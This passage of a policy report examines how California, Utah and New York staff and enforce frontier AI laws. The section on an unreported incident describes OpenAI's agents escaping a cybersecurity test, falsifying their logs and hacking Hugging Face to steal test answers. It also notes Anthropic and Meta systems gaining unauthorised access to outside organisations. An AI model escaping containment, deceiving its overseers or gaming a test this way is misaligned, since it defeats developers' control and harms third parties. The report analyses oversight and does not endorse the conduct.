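| Office of Emergency Services (OES) | Run channels for incident reports and confidential risk summaries; review developers' incident reports; report on them to legislators every year from 2027 | Review reports from the public; accept an equivalent federal reporting rule |
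| Attorney General, who heads the Department of Justice | Report on whistleblowers' disclosures every year from 2027 | Sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| Department of Technology | Review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes | – |
| Consortium in the Government Operations Agency | Plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, once the state funds the work | – |

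OES must review developers' incident reports, but it only has to receive their risk summaries and keep them secure. These summaries cover a developer's internal use of its own models, which outsiders know little about. Developers send them every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the filings could become a formality unless OES analyses and shares what it learns. Useful analysis would need someone with frontier expertise.

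SB 53 doesn't require any official to test a model, inspect a developer's systems or check whether a published risk assessment is correct. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030 and let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered. Legislators removed both provisions to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

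Without audits, the Attorney General has to learn about violations from other sources. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. But Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed the whistleblower protections. The new protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, and exclude contractors. An engineer on another team who noticed a false safety claim would have to rely on California's older law, which protects employees who report illegal conduct.

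### Ten positions

Governor Gavin Newsom's budget for 2026–27 proposed ten positions to carry out SB 53. OES would get two, with $618,000 a year. The Department of Justice would get eight, with $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year after that, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). For scale, the same agenda lists three positions and $668,000 for OES to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations, though evacuations are much more common than AI catastrophes.

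On 28 May, an agenda of the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee proposed approving both SB 53 requests unchanged. The Assembly Budget Committee's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* also approved them. The state has since enacted its budget, very probably with all ten positions. The fiscal year began in July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, so OES presumably started the work with its existing staff.

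OES's role seems to have been something of an afterthought. According to a California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the Department of Justice would review the incident reports and need an estimated eight staff. The final law gave those reports to OES, but the Department of Justice still got its eight positions. The amendments came so late that legislators voted without an estimate of the cost to OES.

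Those eight were to be attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries in the department's Consumer Protection Section, with money for outside consultants. This is a sensible team for suing a company over a false statement. It includes no model testers, although the consultants could supply some testing expertise.

The budget also limits pay. The money averages $309,000 per position at OES and $275,000 at the Department of Justice, and it must normally cover benefits and other costs as well as salaries. Anthropic's salaries for model evaluators start at $320,000, which is more than either figure. An evaluator who already lives in the Bay Area could work for the state without moving far, but would probably take a large pay cut.

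Legislators had reason to think California's Department of Justice needed more technical knowledge. In 2025 they considered SB 69, a bill to require the department to designate an AI team and recruit or train experts for it. Two Assembly committees supported the bill, 14–0 and 12–0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025).

OES has hired at least one specialist, according to the author list in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53. Michael Chen came to the office from the University of Oxford in Britain, where he worked on frontier AI policy. Two other contributors to the report have joined frontier developers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who helped lead the governor's expert group on frontier AI, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball is at OpenAI. Three people are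 too few to show a trend.

### An incident that nobody had to report

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity test. They exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and falsified parts of their activity logs. They also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in what amounted to an attempt to steal the test's answers. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

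Most of the law's definition of a "critical safety incident" clearly did not apply. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but no harm on that scale had occurred.

The rule on deception is harder to apply. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. This applies even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI's agents had falsified their logs, and a test of hacking skill is not obviously a test designed to elicit deception. Experienced evaluators might also disagree about whether the episode showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. Snow may well have been right, but OES needs frontier expertise to answer such technical questions with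 confidence.

SB 53 did not cover several other incidents either, including cases in which systems from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. An OES spokesperson said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is a reasonable general rule, since two officials could not review every security fault at every developer. But the OpenAI incident was serious enough that California should probably have heard about it through its frontier AI reporting system. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, had warned that the law's high bar might leave governments with too little information to address future harms.

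The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the hack. He could use SB 53 even if OpenAI had no duty to report it, because the company must follow its own framework, and every large developer's framework must address models that circumvent oversight during internal use. His staff can compare OpenAI's promises with its records, as in an ordinary audit, but they would need technical help to decide whether the safeguards had been adequate. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for a company of this size. It is 0.0025% of a year's revenue for a developer that takes in $40 billion.

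Outsiders cannot easily judge how well OES handles the reports it receives, because SB 53 exempts those reports from California's public records law and the first annual summary is not due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The incident has added to the pressure for a stronger law. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, publicly called for changes to SB 53. By mid-September Newsom had signed new bills on independent audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill to put "speed limits" on AI development, CBS News reported in *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

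### How much proximity helped California

California got good advice from its universities. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Newsom asked a group of experts to suggest principles for a new law. Scholars at Stanford and Berkeley did much of the work on the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which came out three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The state's science fellows can also help legislators understand such reports.

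The report recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Ziosi and a dozen co-authors explain that under SB 53, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices because the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. They would have this advantage wherever they were located. The state still has to verify what the companies claim, and Ziosi's group concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluation and assessment.

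New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), though neither hosts most of the developers. New York's legislature passed its bill, the RAISE Act, before Newsom signed SB 53. A state can evidently write a frontier AI law without having most of the developers nearby, particularly once another state has published a model to copy.

California has a legal advantage as the developers' home state. A company with its headquarters there can hardly dispute that the state's courts have authority over it, and many potential witnesses live where the state can subpoena them. This advantage depends on the state border rather than distance. A state investigator in San Diego, about 450 miles from San Francisco, has the same powers as one in Oakland.

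The industry also has more influence over a state that hosts it. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom to object to SB 1047. The state's finances have also come to depend on AI. The California Senate Republican Caucus' *2026-27 Enacted Budget* reports that taxes associated with the industry are supporting the budget, and that expected revenue over three years is $18 billion higher than in Newsom's January proposal. The extra revenue could pay for more than ten people to oversee the industry, but it also gives the state another reason to be cautious about regulating it.

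Not everyone in the industry wants weaker rules, though, and being near the labs brings California's politicians into contact with safety advocates in the industry as well as its lobbyists. Anthropic supported SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, received hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from Anthropic and OpenAI employees when he ran for Congress in 2026.

### Utah's learning laboratory

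Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect in May 2024 and created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The small office is part of the state's Department of Commerce, which licenses professionals and enforces consumer protection law. Its first director, Zach Boyd, was a mathematician at Brigham Young University, about 45 miles from Salt Lake City, so Utah found a technical leader without recruiting from a frontier developer.

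The office runs a "learning laboratory", which studies one use of AI at a time with companies, academics and other experts and then recommends policy. Its first topic was mental health. In 2025, within a year of the laboratory's opening, the legislature passed a law that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI, restricts the sale of users' personal data and limits advertising in conversations.

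Utah can also offer a company a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which gives it temporary relief from certain state rules, such as a lower fine or time to correct a violation before the state imposes a penalty. In return, the company accepts limits on its trial and reports the results. ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app for teenagers, signed one of the early agreements.

A more ambitious trial began in January 2026 with Doctronic, a New York company. Its AI system renews prescriptions for common long-term medicines without a doctor approving each one. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system worked more independently.

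Doctors and pharmacists can judge most of that trial by checking whether the system renewed a prescription when it should have. Utah already has people with that knowledge, and they don't need to know how to train a frontier model. The state also gets access to data that a company might otherwise keep to itself, because the company needs the state's permission. A shortage of local frontier experts is therefore a minor problem for this kind of oversight.

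The same bargain would not work with a frontier developer. OpenAI and Anthropic need no licence from Utah to train or release a model, so the state has no regulatory relief to offer in exchange for access to unreleased systems. Moving the office to San Francisco would not change this. Utah could pass a law like SB 53, but it has no large group of developers in the state.

The office's results so far are a law and some controlled trials, and it is too early to tell whether the trials have made AI products safer. The office is also meant to encourage innovation, which gives it some reason to want the trials to succeed, so researchers outside the state government and the companies should check the data.

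Utah can enforce ordinary law against distant companies without help from its AI office. In 2025 the state sued Snap, a California company, partly over Snapchat's My AI chatbot. Such a case mainly requires lawyers, documents and perhaps a hired technical expert.

### Fifty states or one federal overseer

If every state created the same ten positions as California, the states would together need 500 people and about $141 million a year. That sum is 14 times the appropriation for the federal testing centre and more than the budget of UK AISI. Most of the staff would read similar reports from the same few companies. The money could instead pay for the enlarged federal centre that the Federation of American Scientists proposed.

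Frontier models are also a national problem because a dangerous model released in San Francisco is available in Salt Lake City the same day. A federal tester needs to examine it only once. Different state laws can give companies extra paperwork without producing more information. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states disagree on key definitions and on which systems and companies to cover.

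President Trump argued for a single national AI policy in an executive order of 11 December 2025. He told the US Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose access to some federal broadband money. He also asked for a proposal for a federal law that would override conflicting state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

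An executive order can't repeal a state law, and California was still implementing SB 53 in November 2026. The administration has pressured Republican states too. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had worked at Google, proposed requiring frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans. The White House opposed his bill. As of October, only California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws.

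States reply that they act because Washington has not. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) said the law filled a gap left by the federal government's failure to pass a comprehensive AI policy. The state of the federal testing centre supports this argument. It has little money, no permanent director and no power to demand a model, so it could hardly take over from the states now.

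Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he did not regret it and that a federal safety institute would be the better regulator. He is probably right that testing should happen at the federal level. But a federal law that cancelled state duties before Congress had built such an institute would reduce oversight in the meantime. Duties are also easier to write than to put into practice. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a federal framework proposed by OpenAI and found that its main requirements, including risk evaluations and third-party audits, depended on unstated prerequisites.

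SB 53 contains a partial compromise that lets OES allow developers to follow a federal rule on incident reports instead of California's, if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. OES must withdraw this permission if the federal rule falls below that standard. Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary model testing would probably not qualify, since it concerns access to models rather than incident reports. Congress could apply the same principle more widely by letting federal rules replace state ones only when a federal body has the staff and powers to enforce them.

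### Sharing experts between states

States could also avoid much of the duplication by sharing experts. In November 2025 the attorneys general of Utah and North Carolina, a Republican and a Democrat, announced an AI task force with OpenAI and Microsoft. State lawyers can use it to learn from people who understand the technology, but some of those people work for two companies that the states may have to investigate. Attorneys general also cooperate without industry partners. In December 2025 dozens of them signed a letter asking AI companies to deal with harmful chatbot answers and accept independent audits. Such letters spread the legal work across states but don't supply experts who can test a model.

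Emergency services already have a better method, the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, created in 1996. Under it, one state sends help to another during a disaster and the recipient reimburses it. Similarly, California pays for its public bodies to join a multistate centre that exchanges information on cyber threats, according to Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, which also hosts the SB 53 reporting portal. A similar arrangement for AI could employ perhaps 20 evaluators whom any member state could call on after an incident, so Utah could use evaluators who work in Berkeley.

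Confidentiality would be an obstacle to a shared team. SB 53 lets OES pass incident reports to the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which probably means California's own. The provision does not mention the summaries of internal risk, which OES must restrict to people with a specific need to know. California might have to change the law before the team could compare a developer's disclosures to California and New York.

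A lack of legal authority has limited California more than any other constraint. The state has experts nearby and money to hire some, but SB 53 gives its officials no power to test a model or require an audit. Weak political support for stricter rules explains much of why they lack these powers. Utah's main constraint in overseeing frontier developers is also legal, since it has no frontier AI law and those companies need nothing from the state. Its distance from San Francisco has hardly mattered for the work it has chosen to do.

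## New York: an audit of AI enforcement and a new office for frontier developers

It is too early to judge how well California's officials handle incident reports under SB 53, but New York City has enforced a narrower law since July 2023. Local Law 144 covers automated hiring tools, and state auditors have reviewed the city's enforcement of it. The law doesn't cover frontier models, but enforcing it takes many of the same auditing skills. New York State will take on similar work with frontier developers when its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

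### How Local Law 144 works

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use software to rank job applicants or screen them out must hire an independent auditor to check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that the software will assess them. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

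The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 600 people apply for a job and the tool passes 228 of them on to an interview.

| Group | Applicants | Passed on | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.00 |
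| Black women | 100 | 28 | 28% | 0.70 |

The tool advances 36% of all women and 40% of all men, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.90. The ratio for all Black applicants is 0.85. Only the figure for Black women shows a serious gap, which is why auditors must report results for combinations of sex and race as well as for each separately. If a tool gives scores rather than a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

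American employment regulators have a rule of thumb, the "four-fifths rule", that a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination and deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer in this example could publish the 0.70 and keep using the tool without violating it, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

This arithmetic doesn't require frontier AI expertise. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing firm built to automate the required tests. Choosing the data is harder. The city's rules let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which in the example means fewer than 12 people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an auditor can also exclude certain periods if the audit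 discloses this, and that the rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm or what evidence to collect. A regulator therefore needs someone who knows statistics well enough to recognise when such choices have hidden a problem.

### One problem or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, New York's elected financial watchdog, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, made test complaints by phone and repeated one of the department's reviews, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

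The test callers rang 311, the city's general helpline, to complain about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. A software vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that 3 of 12 calls were routed correctly and that there were only two real complaints in two years. Twelve calls are a small sample, but the result makes it hard to treat the lack of complaints as a sign that employers were obeying the law. DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, so the misrouted calls undermined the rest of its enforcement.

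The department had also reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the companies had posted the results properly.

The 17 were potential violations, and DCWP declined to commit to investigating them all, so the true number could be lower. Some companies may also have had more than one. But the 32 companies came from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had published of employers with bias audits online. They had all at least tried to comply, and the comparison does not cover companies that had posted no audit.

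DCWP acknowledged that its own technical ability was limited, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). It had arranged for the city's Office of Technology and Innovation to help it assess tools and compliance. Yet DLA Piper reports that DCWP neither consulted that office about possible violations nor used its own "Enforcement Workbook". The auditors thought these lapses probably extended beyond the 32 companies.

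DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Limited resources are a reasonable argument against searching proactively for violations, which takes staff, but a weaker excuse for not using a workbook the department already had. DCWP accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to consult the technology office, track when annual audits fall due and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it refused to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

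### Why a missing audit proves so little

Before the Comptroller's audit, researchers tried to measure compliance from outside. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 Cornell students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching websites and job listings, as a determined applicant might, in October and November 2023. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

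| Employers | Number searched | Posted a bias audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents, but this doesn't show that the rest were breaking the law. An employer with no audit online may not use a hiring tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may also have sent the notices by email or be hiding a bad result. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

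The definition makes this hard to resolve. If two employers use the same model, but one ranks candidates mainly by the score and the other gives the score and the interview equal weight, only the first needs a bias audit. An expert could examine the model in detail without learning which employer was covered. To find out, an investigator would have to ask recruiters how they make decisions and look at their records.

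The audits that employers did publish had suspiciously good results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet in a companion study, auditors of these tools said that many tools, perhaps most, fail that rule, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad audit, because a low ratio on a public website could help a rejected applicant sue, whereas a city fine is unlikely if nobody is checking. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more.

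DCWP could have investigated some of these employers. According to the study, the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the department could look for violations without waiting for a complaint. Its commissioner can also issue subpoenas. The department had less legal reach over the companies that make the tools. Most employers lease the tools from vendors, many of them outside the city, and Local Law 144 puts its duties on the employer. The employer and its auditor often can't see the vendor's training data, so even a diligent city investigator might find that nobody in New York held the evidence.

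### Enforcement in an AI hub

New York ranks second to the Bay Area in workers with AI skills, by CBRE's count. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) counts more than 2,000 startups and notes new offices for Amazon, Google and OpenAI. City leaders want New York to become the "AI capital of the world", according to Gioino's *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (2026). DCWP therefore had many people nearby who could have checked a bias audit. Competition from private employers might explain why it had few of them on staff, but cannot explain why it failed to consult colleagues at the technology office.

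Other parts of the city government have also had trouble keeping track of AI. In August 2026, the Comptroller followed up on a 2023 audit of how city agencies govern their own use of AI. Despite being close to thousands of AI workers, the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no consistent standards for them (City & State, 2026).

DCWP has changed since the audit period, largely because the city has new leaders. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became commissioner in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale warns clients to expect more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. A firm that sells legal advice has some interest in stressing the danger, but the department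 does have new resources, including a Research and Analytics Division that helped recover $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash for its workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*.

The DoorDash case was about wages, so it is only indirect evidence that DCWP can now assess a bias audit, but it does show that a city agency can employ capable data analysts once its leaders decide to. A better test would be for the Comptroller's staff to review another 32 companies and check whether the department still misses most of the problems they find.

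The City Council also heard from people with frontier expertise at a hearing on AI in October 2026. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, called the industry's approach "extremely reckless", according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified too. Such witnesses can inform legislators in an afternoon, much as OTA's panellists did, but the state will need experts for longer to review developers' reports every quarter.

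### What the RAISE Act requires

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which brought the act closer to California's SB 53.

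The main duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, register with the state and file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Those sums are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a developer at the threshold, and a trivial share for the largest developers.

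New York's biggest departure from California was creating a dedicated office. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can make rules and sits within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers. Hochul named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. It will receive the incident reports and risk assessments, publish an annual report on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the Act. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it can also accept a federal rule on incident reporting in place of the state's. It shares enforcement with the state Attorney General.

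The power to make rules could matter a great deal. A developer might describe a dangerous-capability test in one paragraph, without saying how many attempts the model had or whether its safeguards were on. If the Act allows it, DIGIT could write a rule requiring those details, whereas California's officials would have to ask legislators to change the law. But DIGIT would probably need someone who has run such tests to know which details to require.

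The amendments adopted some of California's key definitions, so DIGIT may have to decide whether an episode counts as a critical safety incident, a question that arose when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. A developer that isn't sure will want an answer before the three-day reporting deadline. An office without a frontier specialist would have to accept the developer's reading of the facts or find outside help quickly.

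### Who will run the office and who will pay

Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026. Gilman had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in Santa Barbara, California. He is a technology lawyer who also teaches compliance at Fordham University in New York (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

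Gilman's background suits the first part of the job, which is to write the forms, set up secure filing and decide when a report is incomplete. A compliance lawyer knows how companies try to satisfy such demands while disclosing as little as possible. He also has fewer obvious conflicts of interest than someone from OpenAI or Anthropic would, because he comes from a company that trains no frontier models. But his experience is in compliance rather than testing models, so the office will need other people to judge whether a developer's evaluations were any good.

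DIGIT had little time to hire them. Gilman was appointed 102 days before the Act was due to take effect, which is about how long the average federal hire takes. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and developers have until 1 January to register. DIGIT may also have to divide its staff between several tasks. When Hochul proposed it early in 2026, she wanted it to oversee digital safety and technology governance more generally, according to the National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026).

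Attorney General Letitia James has been building a second team. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that she announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act on 17 November. Her office also runs a portal where technology workers can report dangerous or illegal AI development. The portal could help DIGIT with the problem DCWP could not solve, since an employee may know that a published safety claim is false even if nothing on the company's website reveals it.

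DFS covers most of its ordinary costs by charging the companies it supervises, and registration will give it a list of developers it could charge in the same way. If DIGIT employed ten people at the average cost of California's ten SB 53 positions, it would need about $2.8 million a year. Split equally among five to eight developers, that would be $350,000 to $565,000 each, or at most about 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company covered. Compulsory fees would make the office less dependent on annual budget fights, which have weakened the federal testing centre and GAO. They would also threaten its independence less than voluntary fees threaten a private evaluator's, because a developer could not avoid paying by choosing a more lenient examiner.

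### Is a financial regulator the right home?

DFS already does much of what the Act requires. It makes detailed rules for powerful companies, handles confidential filings and imposes penalties. Since 2017 it has required banks and insurers to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, so its staff know how incomplete these early reports can be and how to follow them up. It has also begun to treat frontier models as a risk to the companies it supervises. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that DFS told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful new model may be a reason to update their cyber risk assessments.

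Financial regulators are also used to sharing confidential information with one another. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing financial regulation platform to pass confidential AI safety reports between states. That could help a shared team of state evaluators, though California's confidentiality rules would still apply.

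Other state agencies look like weaker choices than DFS. The Attorney General's lawyers are good at building a case after something has gone wrong, but less suited to reviewing routine quarterly reports. An emergency agency, which California chose, has more experience responding to disasters than supervising companies. DFS also has large offices in Manhattan, so it can recruit AI workers there without asking them to move to Albany.

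The comparison with banking has limits, though. A bank needs permission to operate, and DFS examiners can inspect its books and loan files. The law firm Alston & Bird observes that the RAISE Act extends the department's authority to large AI developers outside finance. But the duties described above require developers only to register, publish and report, not to hand over a model for testing. Bank examiners can also compare a balance sheet with accounting standards that both sides accept, whereas frontier AI has no equally settled standard for how much testing is enough.

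DFS staff could therefore confirm that every developer had filed an assessment on time, with the required sections, and still not know whether the tests behind it were sound. DCWP made roughly this mistake with the 32 companies, and a bias audit is much easier to check than an evaluation of whether a model can escape human control. Hochul has said that the state may look into an AI "kill switch". To check that one works, DIGIT would need engineers and access to the developer's systems as well as a written assurance.

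The office could reduce this risk by hiring a few experienced evaluators before it hires many more lawyers, and by requiring the evaluators to sign off on every quarterly assessment it reviews. DCWP's experience suggests that an optional arrangement to consult experts elsewhere in government isn't enough. Universities could also help, including the state-run Binghamton University with its new $55 million AI research centre, although the centre will have few people with frontier expertise at first.

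The White House opposes such state laws and has threatened to challenge them in court, so DIGIT may also have to defend its powers while it is still recruiting. For now, New York's governor and Attorney General strongly support the Act. If the law survives, DIGIT's main constraint will probably be limited legal access, because it can demand reports but has no clear right to test the models they describe.

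Poor management did more damage at DCWP than distance, pay, ties to industry or a lack of legal power, since the department made little use of its own procedures or the city's experts. Weak political support probably made this worse, and the extra money and staff under a new mayor suggest that the previous leadership could have changed a lot.

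## Outside evaluators and inspectors stationed at the companies

New York's new office can demand a developer's safety reports, but its staff will have to trust much of what they read. Someone working inside the company could compare those reports with its internal records. A developer can choose to let a private evaluator do this, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026, or the law can force it to admit a public inspector, as nuclear plants and large banks must. In either case the experts work where the company is, so they don't have to move to Washington.

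### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, spent the late summer and autumn of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Overseers need to know this because they have less time to check a model and its successor when the first helps build the second.

METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or roughly six months of one person's time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and took no payment, but used free tokens (credit for running Anthropic's models), mostly to analyse data. METR's list of what Anthropic provided, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes measurements from several stages of training, the computing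 used in each, test scores for unreleased models and the company's own estimates of the speed-up.

Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so the work was closer to an audit of records than to an evaluation of a model.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

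acceleration = yearly gain in score since October 2025 ÷ yearly gain before it

| Estimate | Acceleration | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, models from all developers | 1.4 | – |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. METR also found that most of the alternative assumptions about task difficulty fit the data about equally well. The benchmark results alone are therefore compatible with a small speed-up, and the team's confidence also depended on other evidence.

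METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the old rate of progress was 1 and the new rate is 2, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 without AI. In informal polls on Slack, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave this little weight. A researcher who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for the computers to run them.

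AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR made a narrower claim, because progress is much easier to measure on tasks with a clear right answer than on open-ended research.

### What a reader can check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by warning that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say which findings depended on the redacted material.

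Readers can recalculate the trend from the scores of released models, but Mowshowitz points out that those scores alone could reflect a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The scores of unreleased models are stronger evidence of a lasting change, but readers can't run those models to confirm them. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow its research down, which is crucial to any forecast. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said they left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

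Even so, METR saw a more precise estimate than the public did. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as large but short of a doubling, according to Brinsa. The confidential version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on expectations for future models rather than on what it had observed, so METR's review may have had little influence on the decision.

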